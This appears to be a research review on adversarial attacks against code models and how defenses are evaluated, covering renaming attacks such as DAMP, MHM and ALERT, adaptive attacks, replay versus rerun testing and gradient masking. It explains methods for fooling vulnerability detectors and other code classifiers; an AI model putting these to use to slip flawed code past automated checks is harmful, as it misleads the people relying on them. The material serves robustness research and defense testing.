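# Adaptive and stronger attacks for evaluating defenses of code models

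## What does it mean to say that a code model withstands attack?

A code model is a neural network that takes program code as input and makes a prediction about it. Some code models suggest a name for a function, given its body. Others flag functions that contain a security defect, detect clones (pairs of code fragments that do the same job), guess who wrote a piece of code, or spot a variable used in the wrong place. As is well known for image classifiers, an attacker can often make any of these models give a wrong answer by changing the input in a way that shouldn't matter. For code, such changes are called semantics-preserving edits, which alter a program's text but not what it does. The simplest is renaming a variable.

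Researchers have proposed many defenses against such edits and usually report how often the defended model still answers correctly under attack. That figure depends on the attack as much as on the model, so interpreting it requires careful definitions.

### One renamed variable

In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attack code2vec, a model that predicts a function's name from its body. Given a short Java function that sorts an array, code2vec correctly predicts "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. When they rename the parameter `array` to `ttypes` and change nothing else, the function still sorts, but code2vec predicts "contains" with a probability of 99.97%. If they instead leave every existing line unchanged and declare one unused variable, `int upperhexdigits`, the prediction becomes "escape" with a probability of 100%.

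Yefet and colleagues chose both wrong answers in advance, which makes their attacks targeted. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. This is easier for the attacker, so a convincing claim of robustness has to cover non-targeted attacks.

A reviewer might notice a variable name like `ttypes`, and other attacks use stranger names than that. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attack can succeed with natural names. In one example, renaming `buffer` to `queue` changes the prediction of a classifier built on CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code and English text. The attack, called ALERT, chooses replacement names from those the pre-trained model suggests for the surrounding code. Human judges rated the resulting programs 3.95 out of 5 for naturalness on average, against 2.18 for an older attack that picks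 names at random from a large list.

Wrong function names are mostly a nuisance, but a missed vulnerability or a bug introduced by a model is worse. Yefet and colleagues also attacked a model that predicts which variable belongs in a blank in C# code. When they renamed a local variable in a different method from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, the model filled the blank with the wrong field. That field had the same type as the right one, so the program still compiled but contained a bug.

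An attacker who alters an image has to keep the change too small for a person to notice. In code, a reader can see every changed character, so researchers instead require that the program's behavior stay the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) give the full condition in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*. Given a program x that the model correctly classifies as y, an adversarial version must obey all the rules of the language, produce the same output as x on every legal input, and cause the model to give a label other than y.

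The first two conditions can greatly reduce an attack's measured success rate. Zhang and colleagues took an attack designed for English sentences and ran it on a code classifier. The attack changed the prediction 92.5% of the time, but only 11.1% of the altered texts were still valid programs, so the success rate was 10.3%.

### Threat models and scores

A claim that a code model is robust refers to a particular attacker. The threat model specifies which edits this attacker may make, what the attacker knows, and how much effort is allowed. For code, it usually lists the permitted kinds of edit, such as renaming local variables or inserting code that never runs, and sets an edit budget k, the maximum number of places in one program that the attacker may change.

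An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker can only submit programs and see the predictions, often with their probabilities. What the attacker knows about the defense also matters. When Yefet and colleagues tested filters that clean up suspicious names before a program reaches the code model, they assumed that the attacker had access to the model but not to the filter. Such a test can support a claim about attackers who don't know that the filter exists, but not about the more worrying attackers who do.

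Researchers disagree about how much effort an attacker should be allowed. A search budget is the number of model queries, gradient steps or restarts that the attacker may use on one program. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, regard artificial limits on computing power as meaningless. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A query limit makes more sense for a model behind a paid interface, where each attempt costs money. But then the robustness claim holds only up to that limit, and evaluators should state the limit when they make the claim.

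Two scores do most of the reporting. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that an attack turns wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all test programs that the model still handles correctly after the attack has done its best. If the attacker leaves alone the programs that the model already gets wrong, the two are tied together:

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

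Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a code model withstands attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked two classifiers that sort C and C++ programs by which of 104 exercises they solve, and the more accurate one was easier to break. A standard recurrent network had 92.9% accuracy and lost 71.3% of its correct predictions under attack. ASTNN, which works on the program's syntax tree and was then the best model on this dataset, had 98.2% accuracy but lost 92.1% of its correct predictions. If those rates hold over the whole test set, robust accuracy is about 27% for the recurrent network and 8% for ASTNN.

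Function naming needs a different measure because a predicted name can be partly right. For this task, researchers usually report the F1 score, which gives credit for the correct words in the name, and compare it before and after the attack. A ten-point fall in F1 doesn't mean that the attack changed the model's predictions for a tenth of the programs, so comparing the two kinds of result can be misleading.

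A robustness score also depends on how the tester combines several attacks. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on ten programs that the model handles correctly. One breaks programs 1 to 4 and the other breaks programs 4 to 7. Each attack alone fails on six programs, so a paper that reports only its strongest attack would give a robustness of 60%. A real attacker would try both on every program and break seven. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the attack that works best on it, so that a program counts as robust only if every attack tried on it fails. In this example, that gives 30%.

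Most of the serious defenses for code models involve adversarial training, which means training on the most harmful edited version of each program that an attack can find. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, carried the idea over from images. Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on a program x with label y. Adversarial training replaces each loss with the worst one the attacker could cause:

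minimize over w: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed edits q of L(w, q(x), y) ]

Here q is any sequence of up to k edits with their details filled in, such as which variable to rename and to what. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for realistic programs, so training uses an attack to approximate it. The defense therefore depends on how well that attack finds harmful edits, because the model isn't trained on the ones it misses.

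Researchers use the term "adversarial training" loosely. Zhang and colleagues use it for a weaker method, in which they generate adversarial programs against a finished model, add them to the training set, and train a new model from scratch on the enlarged set. They don't rerun the attack as the new model's weights change, so they never search for the new model's own weak points.

### Two ways to search for a harmful edit

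Training uses gradients to change a model's weights so that the loss falls. An attacker with white-box access can instead hold the weights fixed and use gradients to find changes to the input that make the loss rise.

With an image this is straightforward, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. A variable name is an entry in a vocabulary, say number 4,012, and there is no such thing as name 4,012.3. Differentiating with respect to the index gives zero almost everywhere. Yefet and colleagues get around this by writing the name as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the current name and a 0 everywhere else. The network multiplies this vector by its table of embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each name internally), and multiplication has a perfectly good derivative. For a non-targeted attack the step is:

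v′ = v + η · ∇L(w, x, y)

where v is the one-hot vector, η is a step size, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to v. The result is a list of scores, one for each name in the vocabulary, and the attacker takes the name with the highest score. For a targeted attack the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the gradient, since now the aim is to make that loss small.

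One gradient computation scores every name in the vocabulary, but the scores are approximate because a gradient describes small movements and swapping one name for another is a large one. The top-scoring name may therefore leave the prediction unchanged. So the attacker renames the variable, runs the model to check, and if the prediction hasn't changed, computes a new gradient from the renamed program. Yefet and colleagues organize this as a breadth-first search with a width (how many top names to try at each step) and a depth (how many steps to take). Against code2vec they used a width of 2 and a depth of 2, so they tried at most six names for the chosen variable. The attack needed a depth of 10 to do nearly as well against GNN-FiLM, a network that operates on a graph of the program. Across their models and tasks, they changed up to 94% of predictions to some wrong answer, and up to 89%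 to an answer chosen in advance.

Structural edits, such as wrapping a function in a try/catch block, have no gradient of their own because an attacker can't make them by degrees. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore list the possible sequences of edits, leave a hole wherever an edit needs a name or a string, and fill the hole by the gradient method. They also tested a weaker attacker who makes the same edits but fills the holes at random, which isolates what the gradient contributes. On a naming model called code2seq, renaming one parameter at random lowered F1 by 0.3 points, and renaming it by gradient lowered it by 4.7. For the try/catch edit, the drops were 1.4 and 7.8 points. A tester who had only the random attacker would have concluded that renaming parameters hardly affects this model.

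Attackers without access to a model's gradients can try edits and keep the ones that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. ALERT starts with a greedy search. It ranks the variables by how much they matter to the prediction. Starting with the most important, it tries each candidate name for a variable and keeps the one that lowers confidence most, then moves to the next variable until the prediction flips or no variables remain. Greedy search is fast, but the best name for one variable alone may not belong to the best combination. If the greedy search fails, ALERT uses a genetic algorithm, which maintains a pool of edited programs, combines and alters them, and keeps those that lower confidence most.

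The attack of Zhang and colleagues, MHM (short for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, after the sampling method it borrows), proposes one random renaming at a time. Write C(x) for the model's confidence in the right label. MHM accepts a move from program x to the renamed program x′ with probability

min{ 1, (1 − C(x′)) / (1 − C(x)) }

If a renaming lowers the confidence from 90% to 80%, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and MHM always accepts it. If a renaming raises the confidence from 90% to 95%, the ratio is one half, and MHM accepts it half of the time. Accepting some bad moves lets the search escape dead ends where any single renaming would raise the confidence. All of these methods rely on changes in confidence, so they have little to guide them when a model's confidence stays at 100% whatever the edit.

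Yang and colleagues ran the MHM and ALERT attacks on the same models with the same candidate names, so that only the search differed. Against CodeBERT on vulnerability prediction, MHM succeeded on 35.66% of programs and ALERT on 53.62%. On clone detection, the figures were 20.05% and 27.79%.

### Why measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound

An attack that finds a harmful edit to a program proves that the model isn't robust on that program, and anyone can check the result. If the attack finds no harmful edit, either none exists or the search missed it, and scoring counts both cases as successes for the defense. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as true robust accuracy, which is the share of programs for which no allowed edit works, and the size of the gap is usually unknown.

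The gap can be enormous because there are so many allowed edits. A function with three local names and 1,000 candidate replacements for each has 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or a billion, possible renamings. An attack limited to 300 queries tries only 300 of them. That isn't enough to test every candidate for the first name, and one greedy pass over all three names would take 3,000 queries.

Suppose a function has a billion possible renamings and one in a million fools the model. The function isn't robust, because a thousand renamings are harmful. Yet 300 random tries would have only about a 0.03% chance of hitting one of them, so the test would almost always record the function as safe. A guided search does much better than random tries, but how much better depends on whether the model's confidence or gradient points toward the harmful renamings, which a defense can change.

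Exhaustive testing is infeasible except in toy cases. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate that a function's n arguments can be renamed in roughly V^n ways, where V is the vocabulary size, which is easily in the thousands. They also prove that finding the worst sequence of edits is PSPACE-hard in general, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving PSPACE-hard problems.

So a low attack success rate is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues used ALERT against GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also uses the flow of data through the program. On clone detection, ALERT succeeded on only 7.96% of programs. The model may be hard to fool by renaming, or ALERT may search it badly. MHM succeeded on about 3.4% in the same test, so a tester who had used only MHM would have reported that the model was even more robust.

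First, the bound assumes that every successful edit was legal. An attack that counts broken programs as successes, as the sentence attack would have done at 92.5%, can make measured robustness lower than true robustness. Second, the robustness of some defenses can be established without searching for attacks. Yefet and colleagues include one that replaces every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol before the model gets the program. Renaming variables then has no effect on the model, but the model also loses any useful information in the names. Outside such special cases, guaranteeing a minimum level of robustness requires certification, which is a proof or a statistical bound on what any allowed edit can do.

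### Three ways to strengthen an attack

If a measured figure is only an upper bound, the natural response is to attack harder. People mean three different things by that, each with different consequences for the original claim.

One way to test a defense is to adapt the attack to it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works and restricted only by the threat model. For example, Yefet and colleagues tested a filter that removes a variable name if it lies too far from the other names in the program. An attacker who knew about the filter could avoid it by searching only for names close to the others. The attack would still only rename variables, within the same limits as before.

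Another way to strengthen an attack is to search the same set of edits more thoroughly. The attacker can make more queries, widen or deepen the search, restart from random points, or run a genetic algorithm after a greedy search fails. This takes more computing time but no insight into the defense.

The remaining option is to allow more edits, by raising k or adding new kinds of edit, but this no longer tests the original claim. If a paper claims robustness to renaming and somebody defeats the model by inserting dead code, the claim about renaming still stands. The result may be important anyway, since a real attacker won't keep to the paper's list of edits. Athalye and colleagues note that breaking a defense is often easy if one steps outside its threat model, and they stayed inside it so that a success would show the original claim to be wrong.

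Testing a model against more edits than it was trained on can also show whether its robustness carries over to stronger attacks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a naming model against an attacker with one edit and then attacked it with five. On one set of Java functions, the attack lowered the model's F1 from 37.8 to 29.7, compared with a drop from 32.3 to 9.8 for a normally trained model. A collapse would not have refuted the claim of robustness to one edit, but because the model kept its performance fairly well, the result is evidence of robustness beyond what the training covered. However, eight kinds of edit give about 32,000 possible sequences of five, and the attack tried only a random sample of them, so 29.7 is also an upper bound on the model's F1 under the strongest five-edit attack.

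Testers often change several things at once. A new attack may use a larger vocabulary, ten times as many queries and a better search. If the measured accuracy then falls, nobody can tell whether the original evaluation was careless or the new attack assumed a different threat model.

### How defenses for image classifiers fell

The vocabulary of adaptive attacks comes from research on images, where the same argument took place earlier and on a larger scale. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

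Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses that had just been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients: images that fooled the model still existed, but the defense deprived the attacker of a gradient that led to them. Athalye and colleagues built attacks for these seven defenses and broke six completely and one partially, staying within each original paper's threat model.

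One of the six, thermometer encoding, is especially relevant to code because it deliberately makes the input discrete. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors built an attack for such inputs, trained the model against it, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues then built a stronger attack, which ran the model normally in the forward pass but computed gradients with a smooth approximation of the encoding. Training against the weaker attack had not prepared the model for this one, and accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without any encoding.

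Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers dismissed a stronger attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the attacks they ran. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of the resizing and padding and reduced accuracy to zero.

Two of the nine defenses held up, both of them forms of adversarial training. Plain adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, while most of the others dropped to single digits or zero under the same limit on pixel changes. Athalye and colleagues tried but failed to reduce its accuracy below what its inventors had claimed.

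By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defenses were testing them with some adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and close to none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defenses from the top conferences, almost all of them tested in this way, and circumvented every one without new techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense without checking whether it suited their own.

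The most instructive case is a defense that Tramèr and colleagues expected to be unable to break, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. The defense paired an image classifier with a set of detectors, one for each class. The classifier predicts a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The designers' own attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes. Only the detector for the predicted class affects the outcome, so most of that effort was wasted. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class, fooled the classifier into predicting it, raised only that class's detector score, and repeated this for every wrong class. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% with the same limit on pixel changes, so almost two thirds of the reported robustness was due to a slightly wrong objective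 in the designers' attack.

From these cases Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They argued from an informal "no free lunch" principle that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust. A standard battery of attacks will therefore always have blind spots, and designers may exploit one without meaning to. They also had some evidence from AutoAttack, then the best automated tool, which had been run on four of the same defenses and only partly broke two that they had broken completely. It also couldn't be applied to many of the other defenses, such as those that detect and reject suspicious inputs.

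The principle is sound for attacks fixed before the attacker sees the defense, but it doesn't apply to a person or program that studies the defense first. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that builds an attack for each defense from reusable parts. In tests on 24 image defenses, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten of them, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest.

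Carlini and Tramèr later helped build a benchmark for this question, AutoAdvExBench, which gives an AI agent the paper and code for an image defense and asks it to produce images that defeat the defense. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defenses rewritten as clean exercises, but 37% of those in their original research code. So with the models of mid-2025, the claim from 2020 was already false for the rewritten defenses but still largely true for the original code. *Claudini* (2026) goes further and proposes research by AI agents as the minimum bar for testing any defense, arguing that such research is an automated form of adaptive attack.

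## Which attacks have defenses for code models been tested with?

Testing a defense means choosing an attack and deciding whether to rerun it on the defended model and whether to adapt it to the defense. If the defense involves training on adversarial programs, it also matters whether the attack used in the test produced those programs. Researchers who defend code models have made these choices in quite different ways, but none of those discussed below built a new attack against the finished defense.

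### Replaying old programs and rerunning the attack

Suppose an attack produces 500 renamed programs that fool a defect detector, and the detector's owners then retrain it on other adversarial programs. They can replay the attack by giving the retrained detector the same 500 programs and counting how many still fool it. Or they can rerun the attack by starting again from the original programs and using the retrained detector's confidence to guide the search for new names.

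A replayed attack is much easier to withstand. The search picked the names in those 500 programs because they exploited the old model's weights, and retraining changes those weights. The old names may stop working while other, untested names work just as well, and a real attacker would look for those.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, made both measurements on the same retrained models. They attacked the pre-trained models CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four tasks: identifying a program's author, detecting clones, sorting programs by the exercise they solve, and detecting vulnerabilities. They split the test programs in half, used successful attacks on one half for fine-tuning (a short additional round of training), and kept the other half for the final test. They did this separately for each search method, including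 greedy search, a genetic algorithm, MHM and ALERT. They took replacement names from two kinds of list, one ranked by similarity to the old name and the other by how little the new name changes the model's internal representation of the whole program.

Averaged over seven search methods, the attack success rates were:

| How the attacker ranks replacement names | Before retraining | After retraining, old programs replayed | After retraining, attack rerun |
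|---|---|---|---|
| By similarity to the old name | 46.3% | 22.8% | 37.1% |
| By similarity of the whole program | 50.4% | 23.4% | 40.8% |

Retraining roughly halved the attacker's success rate when measured by replay, but lowered it by nine or ten percentage points when measured by a fresh attack. Replay therefore made retraining look two and a half to three times as effective as it was.

The true gap may be larger, because the replayed figures seem to use a different denominator. On clone detection, the replayed success rate of a purely random search rose by about 22 points after retraining, yet a fresh random attack succeeded on only 2.59% of programs. These can't both be shares of all the programs the model originally got right. The replayed rate is most likely a share of only the old adversarial programs. If so, the 22.8% in the table corresponds to only about a tenth of all programs,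 and the replay test was even easier to pass than it looks.

Replaying old adversarial examples gave the most clearly misleading result on vulnerability detection. With greedy search and replacement names similar to the originals, the replayed success rate fell by 12.33 points, which made retraining look like a moderately useful defense. But when Wen and colleagues reran the same search on the retrained models, its success rate was higher than before retraining, at 62.43%. Retraining had blocked old adversarial examples, but the search found at least as many new ones.

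Retraining did help on two other tasks. For the same kind of attack, the success rate on sorting programs by exercise fell from about 52% before retraining to 37.8% when the attack was rerun afterwards. On clone detection, it fell from about 15% to 8.4%. Reporting only the replayed rates would hide the difference between these tasks and vulnerability detection, because the replayed rate fell on all three.

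Rerunning an attack on a defended model uses that model's outputs, but it doesn't adapt the attack to the defense, because the search method is unchanged and uses no knowledge of how the defense works. How much this matters depends on the defense. Retraining changes only the model's weights, and a rerun attack already accounts for much of that change by using the new outputs. But if a filter checks names before they reach the model, an unmodified attack may keep trying names that the filter removes.

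### How defenders tested particular defenses

Yefet and colleagues compared several defenses for code2vec against their own gradient attack, DAMP, using only programs that the original model named correctly. Under non-targeted renaming, the undefended model still named 6% of them correctly. Putting the name filter in front of the model raised this to 74%, and adversarial training raised it to 69%. A shorter form of adversarial training, which fine-tunes the finished model for a single pass over adversarial programs, reached only 14%. Limiting the model to 50,000 or 100,000 common variable names, on the theory that it has learned these better, did not help, and accuracy was about 3%.

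Yefet and colleagues used DAMP to help build the strongest of these defenses as well as to test them. They set the filter's distance threshold by measuring how well the filter did against non-targeted renaming on a separate set of programs. Adversarial training used one DAMP step per training program, so the two-step search in the test was only slightly more thorough.

The results strongly suggest that Yefet and colleagues reran DAMP on each retrained model. In one test, the attacker inserted an unused variable to make the model predict the name "run". This worked on 22% of programs against the original model and on 43% against the fine-tuned one. Adversarial programs made for the original model would be unlikely to work better against the fine-tuned one, especially when they must produce one particular wrong answer. The 69% for adversarial training is therefore probably more informative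 than a figure from replaying old adversarial programs, although it still comes from a single attack with a shallow search.

Like MHM's designers, Yang and colleagues also used their own attack, ALERT, to produce training programs. They reported that fine-tuning CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on these programs raised robustness against ALERT by 87.59% and 92.32%, respectively. They also tested with MHM, as Risse and Böhme (2023) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. Using both attacks is better than using ALERT alone, but both only rename identifiers.

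Other researchers later attacked some of these hardened models. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, took three CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned and ran two attacks on them. One was MHM and the other was their own attack, RNNS, which uses the names it has already tried to predict which ones to try next. The success rates were:

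| Hardened CodeBERT model | RNNS | MHM |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 95.37% | 92.23% |
| Authorship | 51.88% | 43.26% |
| Clone detection | 12.90% | 28.17% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with a gain in robustness of almost 90%, because the hardened defect detector lost nearly all of its correct predictions to MHM, an attack two years older than ALERT. Fine-tuning may still have helped with clone detection. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained an undefended clone detector that lost 46.50% of its correct predictions to RNNS and 39.66% to MHM, clearly more than the hardened one lost to either attack. However, this comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models separately.

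Zhang, Ma and colleagues also retrained CodeBERT on programs produced by RNNS and report the success rates of RNNS, MHM and ALERT against the retrained model. They list these rates alongside those from their attacks on the hardened models, so here too they apparently reran the attacks on the retrained model. On defect detection, the success rate of RNNS fell from 69.18% to 40.46%. The rates of MHM and ALERT, which were not used in the training, also fell, from 50.51% to 23.69% for MHM and from 52.29% to 24.53% for ALERT.

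It carried over much less well on Java250, a collection of Java programs sorted into 250 exercises. Retraining cut the success rate of RNNS from 75.12% to 19.67% and that of MHM from 74.03% to 6.65%, but that of ALERT only from 50.50% to 42.91%. ALERT went from the weakest of the three attacks to the strongest. If Zhang, Ma and colleagues had tested only with RNNS, the strongest attack on the undefended model, they would have measured a success rate less than half of ALERT's. One possible reason for the difference is that ALERT gets its replacement names from a pre-trained model while RNNS takes them from real code, so training on names from one source may not fully protect against names from the other.

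*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022) presents SPACE, a defense that trains the model on altered embeddings of names rather than on renamed programs. For every name in a training program, SPACE uses gradients to find a small shift in the embedding that increases the loss as much as possible. It applies the same shift wherever that name occurs and leaves keywords such as `while` alone, since changing them could amount to changing the program. The model then learns to give the right answer despite the shifts. Finding these shifts is much easier than searching over real names, because embeddings can change continuously.

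Since SPACE needs no particular renaming attack for its training, any such attack is new to it. Li and colleagues tested GraphCodeBERT on defect detection with MHM and with two versions of ALERT:

| Training of GraphCodeBERT | MHM | ALERT, greedy search | ALERT, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.17% | 71.89% | 76.95% |
| With extra programs edited at random | 56.24% | 69.91% | 75.91% |
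| With shifts to all embeddings | 52.36% | 69.34% | 73.53% |
| SPACE | 44.32% | 61.01% | 65.89% |

SPACE lowered every attack's success rate by about eleven points and raised ordinary accuracy from 64.06% to 66.12%. This is a modest gain against attacks that were not used in training the defense. The strongest attack still broke two thirds of the model's correct predictions, and robust accuracy under it rose from about 15% to about 23%. None of the attacks was adapted to SPACE, which prepares the model for embedding shifts up to a fixed size. An attacker who knew this could look for legal names whose embeddings lie further away.

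The protocols compare as follows.

| Defense | Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Rerun on the defended model? | Adapted to the defense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding all variable names (Yefet and colleagues) | None | DAMP | Not needed, since renaming cannot affect the model | Not needed |
| Filter for unusual names (Yefet and colleagues) | DAMP, to set the threshold | DAMP | Attacker had no access to the filter | No |
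| Adversarial training and fine-tuning (Yefet and colleagues) | DAMP | DAMP | Apparently | No |
| Fine-tuning on ALERT's programs (Yang and colleagues) | ALERT | ALERT and MHM, later RNNS | Later, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, with RNNS and MHM | No |
| Retraining on RNNS's programs (Zhang, Ma and colleagues) | RNNS | RNNS, MHM and ALERT | Apparently | No |
| SPACE, for defect detection (Li and colleagues) | Shifts of embeddings | MHM and ALERT | Yes | No |
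| SPACE, for code search and question answering (Li and colleagues) | Shifts of embeddings | A fixed set of edited programs | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on renamed programs (Wen and colleagues) | Each of several searches in turn | The same search | Both replayed and rerun | No |

### When the test edits differ from the training edits

Most of the attacks in the table rename variables, in both training and testing. These tests therefore don't show whether a model trained this way has learned to ignore irrelevant features of code in general or only the ones that varied in training.

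Risse and Böhme looked at seven earlier papers that add edited programs to the training data. All seven found that this helped when the test programs had the same kind of edit. Five also tested with a different but related kind of edit, such as another way of renaming.

Risse and Böhme tested vulnerability detectors with eleven edits that don't change a function's behavior. Some rename the function or its parameters, some insert comments, blank space or code that never runs, and one moves the function's body into a new function. The eleventh applies one of the other ten at random. For each edit, they trained a detector on programs edited that way, then tested it on programs with the same edit and on programs with each of the other ten. They repeated this for six pre-trained models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and two collections of C and C++ code.

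When the training data included no edited programs, the edits lowered the models' accuracy by 2.5 points on one collection and their F1 by 4.3 points on the other. Training on the same edit as in the test recovered 69.0% and 66.2% of those losses. Training on a different edit lowered the scores further on average, by 30.2% and 77.5%. These percentages also seem to be shares of the original losses, which would bring the total losses to about 3.3 and 7.6 points.

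These losses are much smaller than attack success rates of 50% or more because Risse and Böhme did not search for harmful edits. They applied each edit once, choosing any new names at random, so their figures describe typical edited programs rather than the worst cases.

Inserted comments lie outside a claim about renaming, but people usually justify training on edited programs more broadly, as a way to stop the model from relying on features unrelated to the vulnerability. Risse and Böhme's results are strong evidence against that justification, at least for these six models and for training on one kind of edit at a time. Risse and Böhme didn't test SPACE or adversarial training with a gradient attack, and either might carry over better to other kinds of edits.

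Risse and Böhme also tested whether detectors respond to edits that fix a vulnerability, which the robustness protocols above don't check. This matters because a model can withstand harmless edits simply because its predictions depend little on the code. The test paired about 13,000 vulnerable functions with the versions developers had fixed. After ordinary training, all six models failed to tell the two versions apart, and on average they did worse than guessing. So a vulnerability detector's low attack success rate needs to be read alongside a test like this one.

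The labels are another problem. Risse and Böhme inspected 100 functions marked as vulnerable in the standard collection, which several of the experiments above use. They confirmed a vulnerability in only 68, found none in 23, and couldn't decide on the other 9. Models reach only about 64% accuracy on this collection, where just over half of the functions are labeled safe. A model barely better than guessing probably has low confidence on many programs, which may be part of why attacks on defect detection succeed so often.

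### Why defenders use these protocols

Saving computation is not a good reason to replay old programs, though it is the most obvious one. An attack needs hundreds or thousands of model runs for each program, and a defender who compares many models has to attack each one, which is inconvenient. In the tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, ALERT needed about 1,080 queries per program against a CodeBERT defect detector. The model classifies about 1,740 of the 2,732 test functions correctly, and attacking all of those takes nearly two million model runs. At 300 runs a second, a plausible rate for a model of this size on one graphics card, that is less than two hours.

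Wen and colleagues reran their attacks on about 180 retrained models, counting every combination of model, task, search method and list of names. Yefet and colleagues report that DAMP's whole search takes a few seconds at most. Computing time is a much better reason to use a weak attack in training than in testing, because the attack has to run on every training program. Even one step of DAMP made training about three times slower. A defender who trained with a weak attack for this reason can still test with a stronger one, because the test set is far smaller and the test happens once. The case for testing with a weak attack is strongest for very large models behind paid interfaces, which charge for queries and may also hide the models' probabilities.

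Defenders also want comparable results. If every model is tested on the same edited programs, differences in scores come from the models rather than the luck of the search, as long as the programs weren't made with a particular model in mind. Replayed attacks don't meet this condition, because the attacker selected the programs for fooling the undefended model. That model gets every one of them wrong, so any other model will look better, whether or not it has a defense.

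Wen and colleagues tested adversarial programs made against one model on other models that had not been retrained. Depending on the search method, 24% to 33% of the programs still worked. An undefended model thus withstands roughly 70% of the programs made against a different model. The retrained models in their experiment withstood about 77%, if the replay rate is calculated on the base suggested above. So most of what looks like robustness in a replay test might come from having different weights. A defender using replay should at least include a control model that has been trained again without the defense.

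Rerunning the same published attacks on every defense makes the comparison fairer, and lets a reader conclude that SPACE withstands ALERT better than ordinary training does. But in the Java250 results, the order of the attacks can reverse after retraining, so ranking defenses by one attack is risky.

At first, the shortage of published attacks was a fair reason to test a defense with only a few. In 2019, Yefet and colleagues knew of no earlier attack to compare theirs with. Within a few years, there were many more. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes a series of attacks on code models, including ALERT, RNNS and GraphCodeAttack. GraphCodeAttack had an average success rate of 84.1% against CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on three tasks. A defender can now run several attacks on each program and count the defense as failing if any of them succeeds. The shortage was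 never a good reason to leave out adaptive attacks, since a defender has to design those for the specific defense and can't expect to find them already published.

Li and colleagues say they used the same edited programs for every model because MHM and ALERT rely on a classifier's confidence in the right label. Code search and question answering don't provide this, because a code search model ranks programs by how well they match a question and a question-answering model writes text. Li and colleagues made the programs with the three kinds of edit that had done the most damage in the experiments of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. On code search, these edits lowered GraphCodeBERT's score for ranking the right program near the top by 6.6 points with ordinary training and by 2.1 with SPACE.

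The obstacle applies to MHM and ALERT as published, but not to attacks in general. An attacker who sees only the ranking could rename variables one at a time and keep each name that pushes the right program further down the results. *Security of Language Models for Code* lists ACCENT, a renaming attack on models that write comments for code. Until someone tests SPACE against a renaming search of this kind, the 2.1 points are closer to an average loss under common edits than to the loss a determined attacker could cause.

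## What is gradient masking when the input is program text?

In gradient masking, harmful edits exist, but the model gives the attacker's search no usable signal for finding them. Running the same search for longer may not help much, as it could if the attack had failed only because the search was too short. The name comes from research on images, where attacks usually follow gradients. Attacks on code often don't use gradients, but most of them can fail in much the same way.

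### Masking in image classifiers

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a very simple example. Take an undefended image classifier and put a step in front of it that rounds each pixel value x, a number between 0 and 1, up to the next of 255 levels:

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

The classifier works as before, apart from a slight loss of precision, so it is still about as easy to fool. But an attacker who computes the gradient gets zero, because a tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves it on the same level.

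Goodfellow was criticizing CLEVER, a score that uses gradients at random points near an image to estimate how large a change the model can withstand. CLEVER would rate this classifier as highly robust, as if the classifier ignored its input. Goodfellow adds that the rounding need not be deliberate, because computers round anyway. If a unit in the network gets close enough to its maximum output, its gradient becomes so small that the computer stores it as zero.

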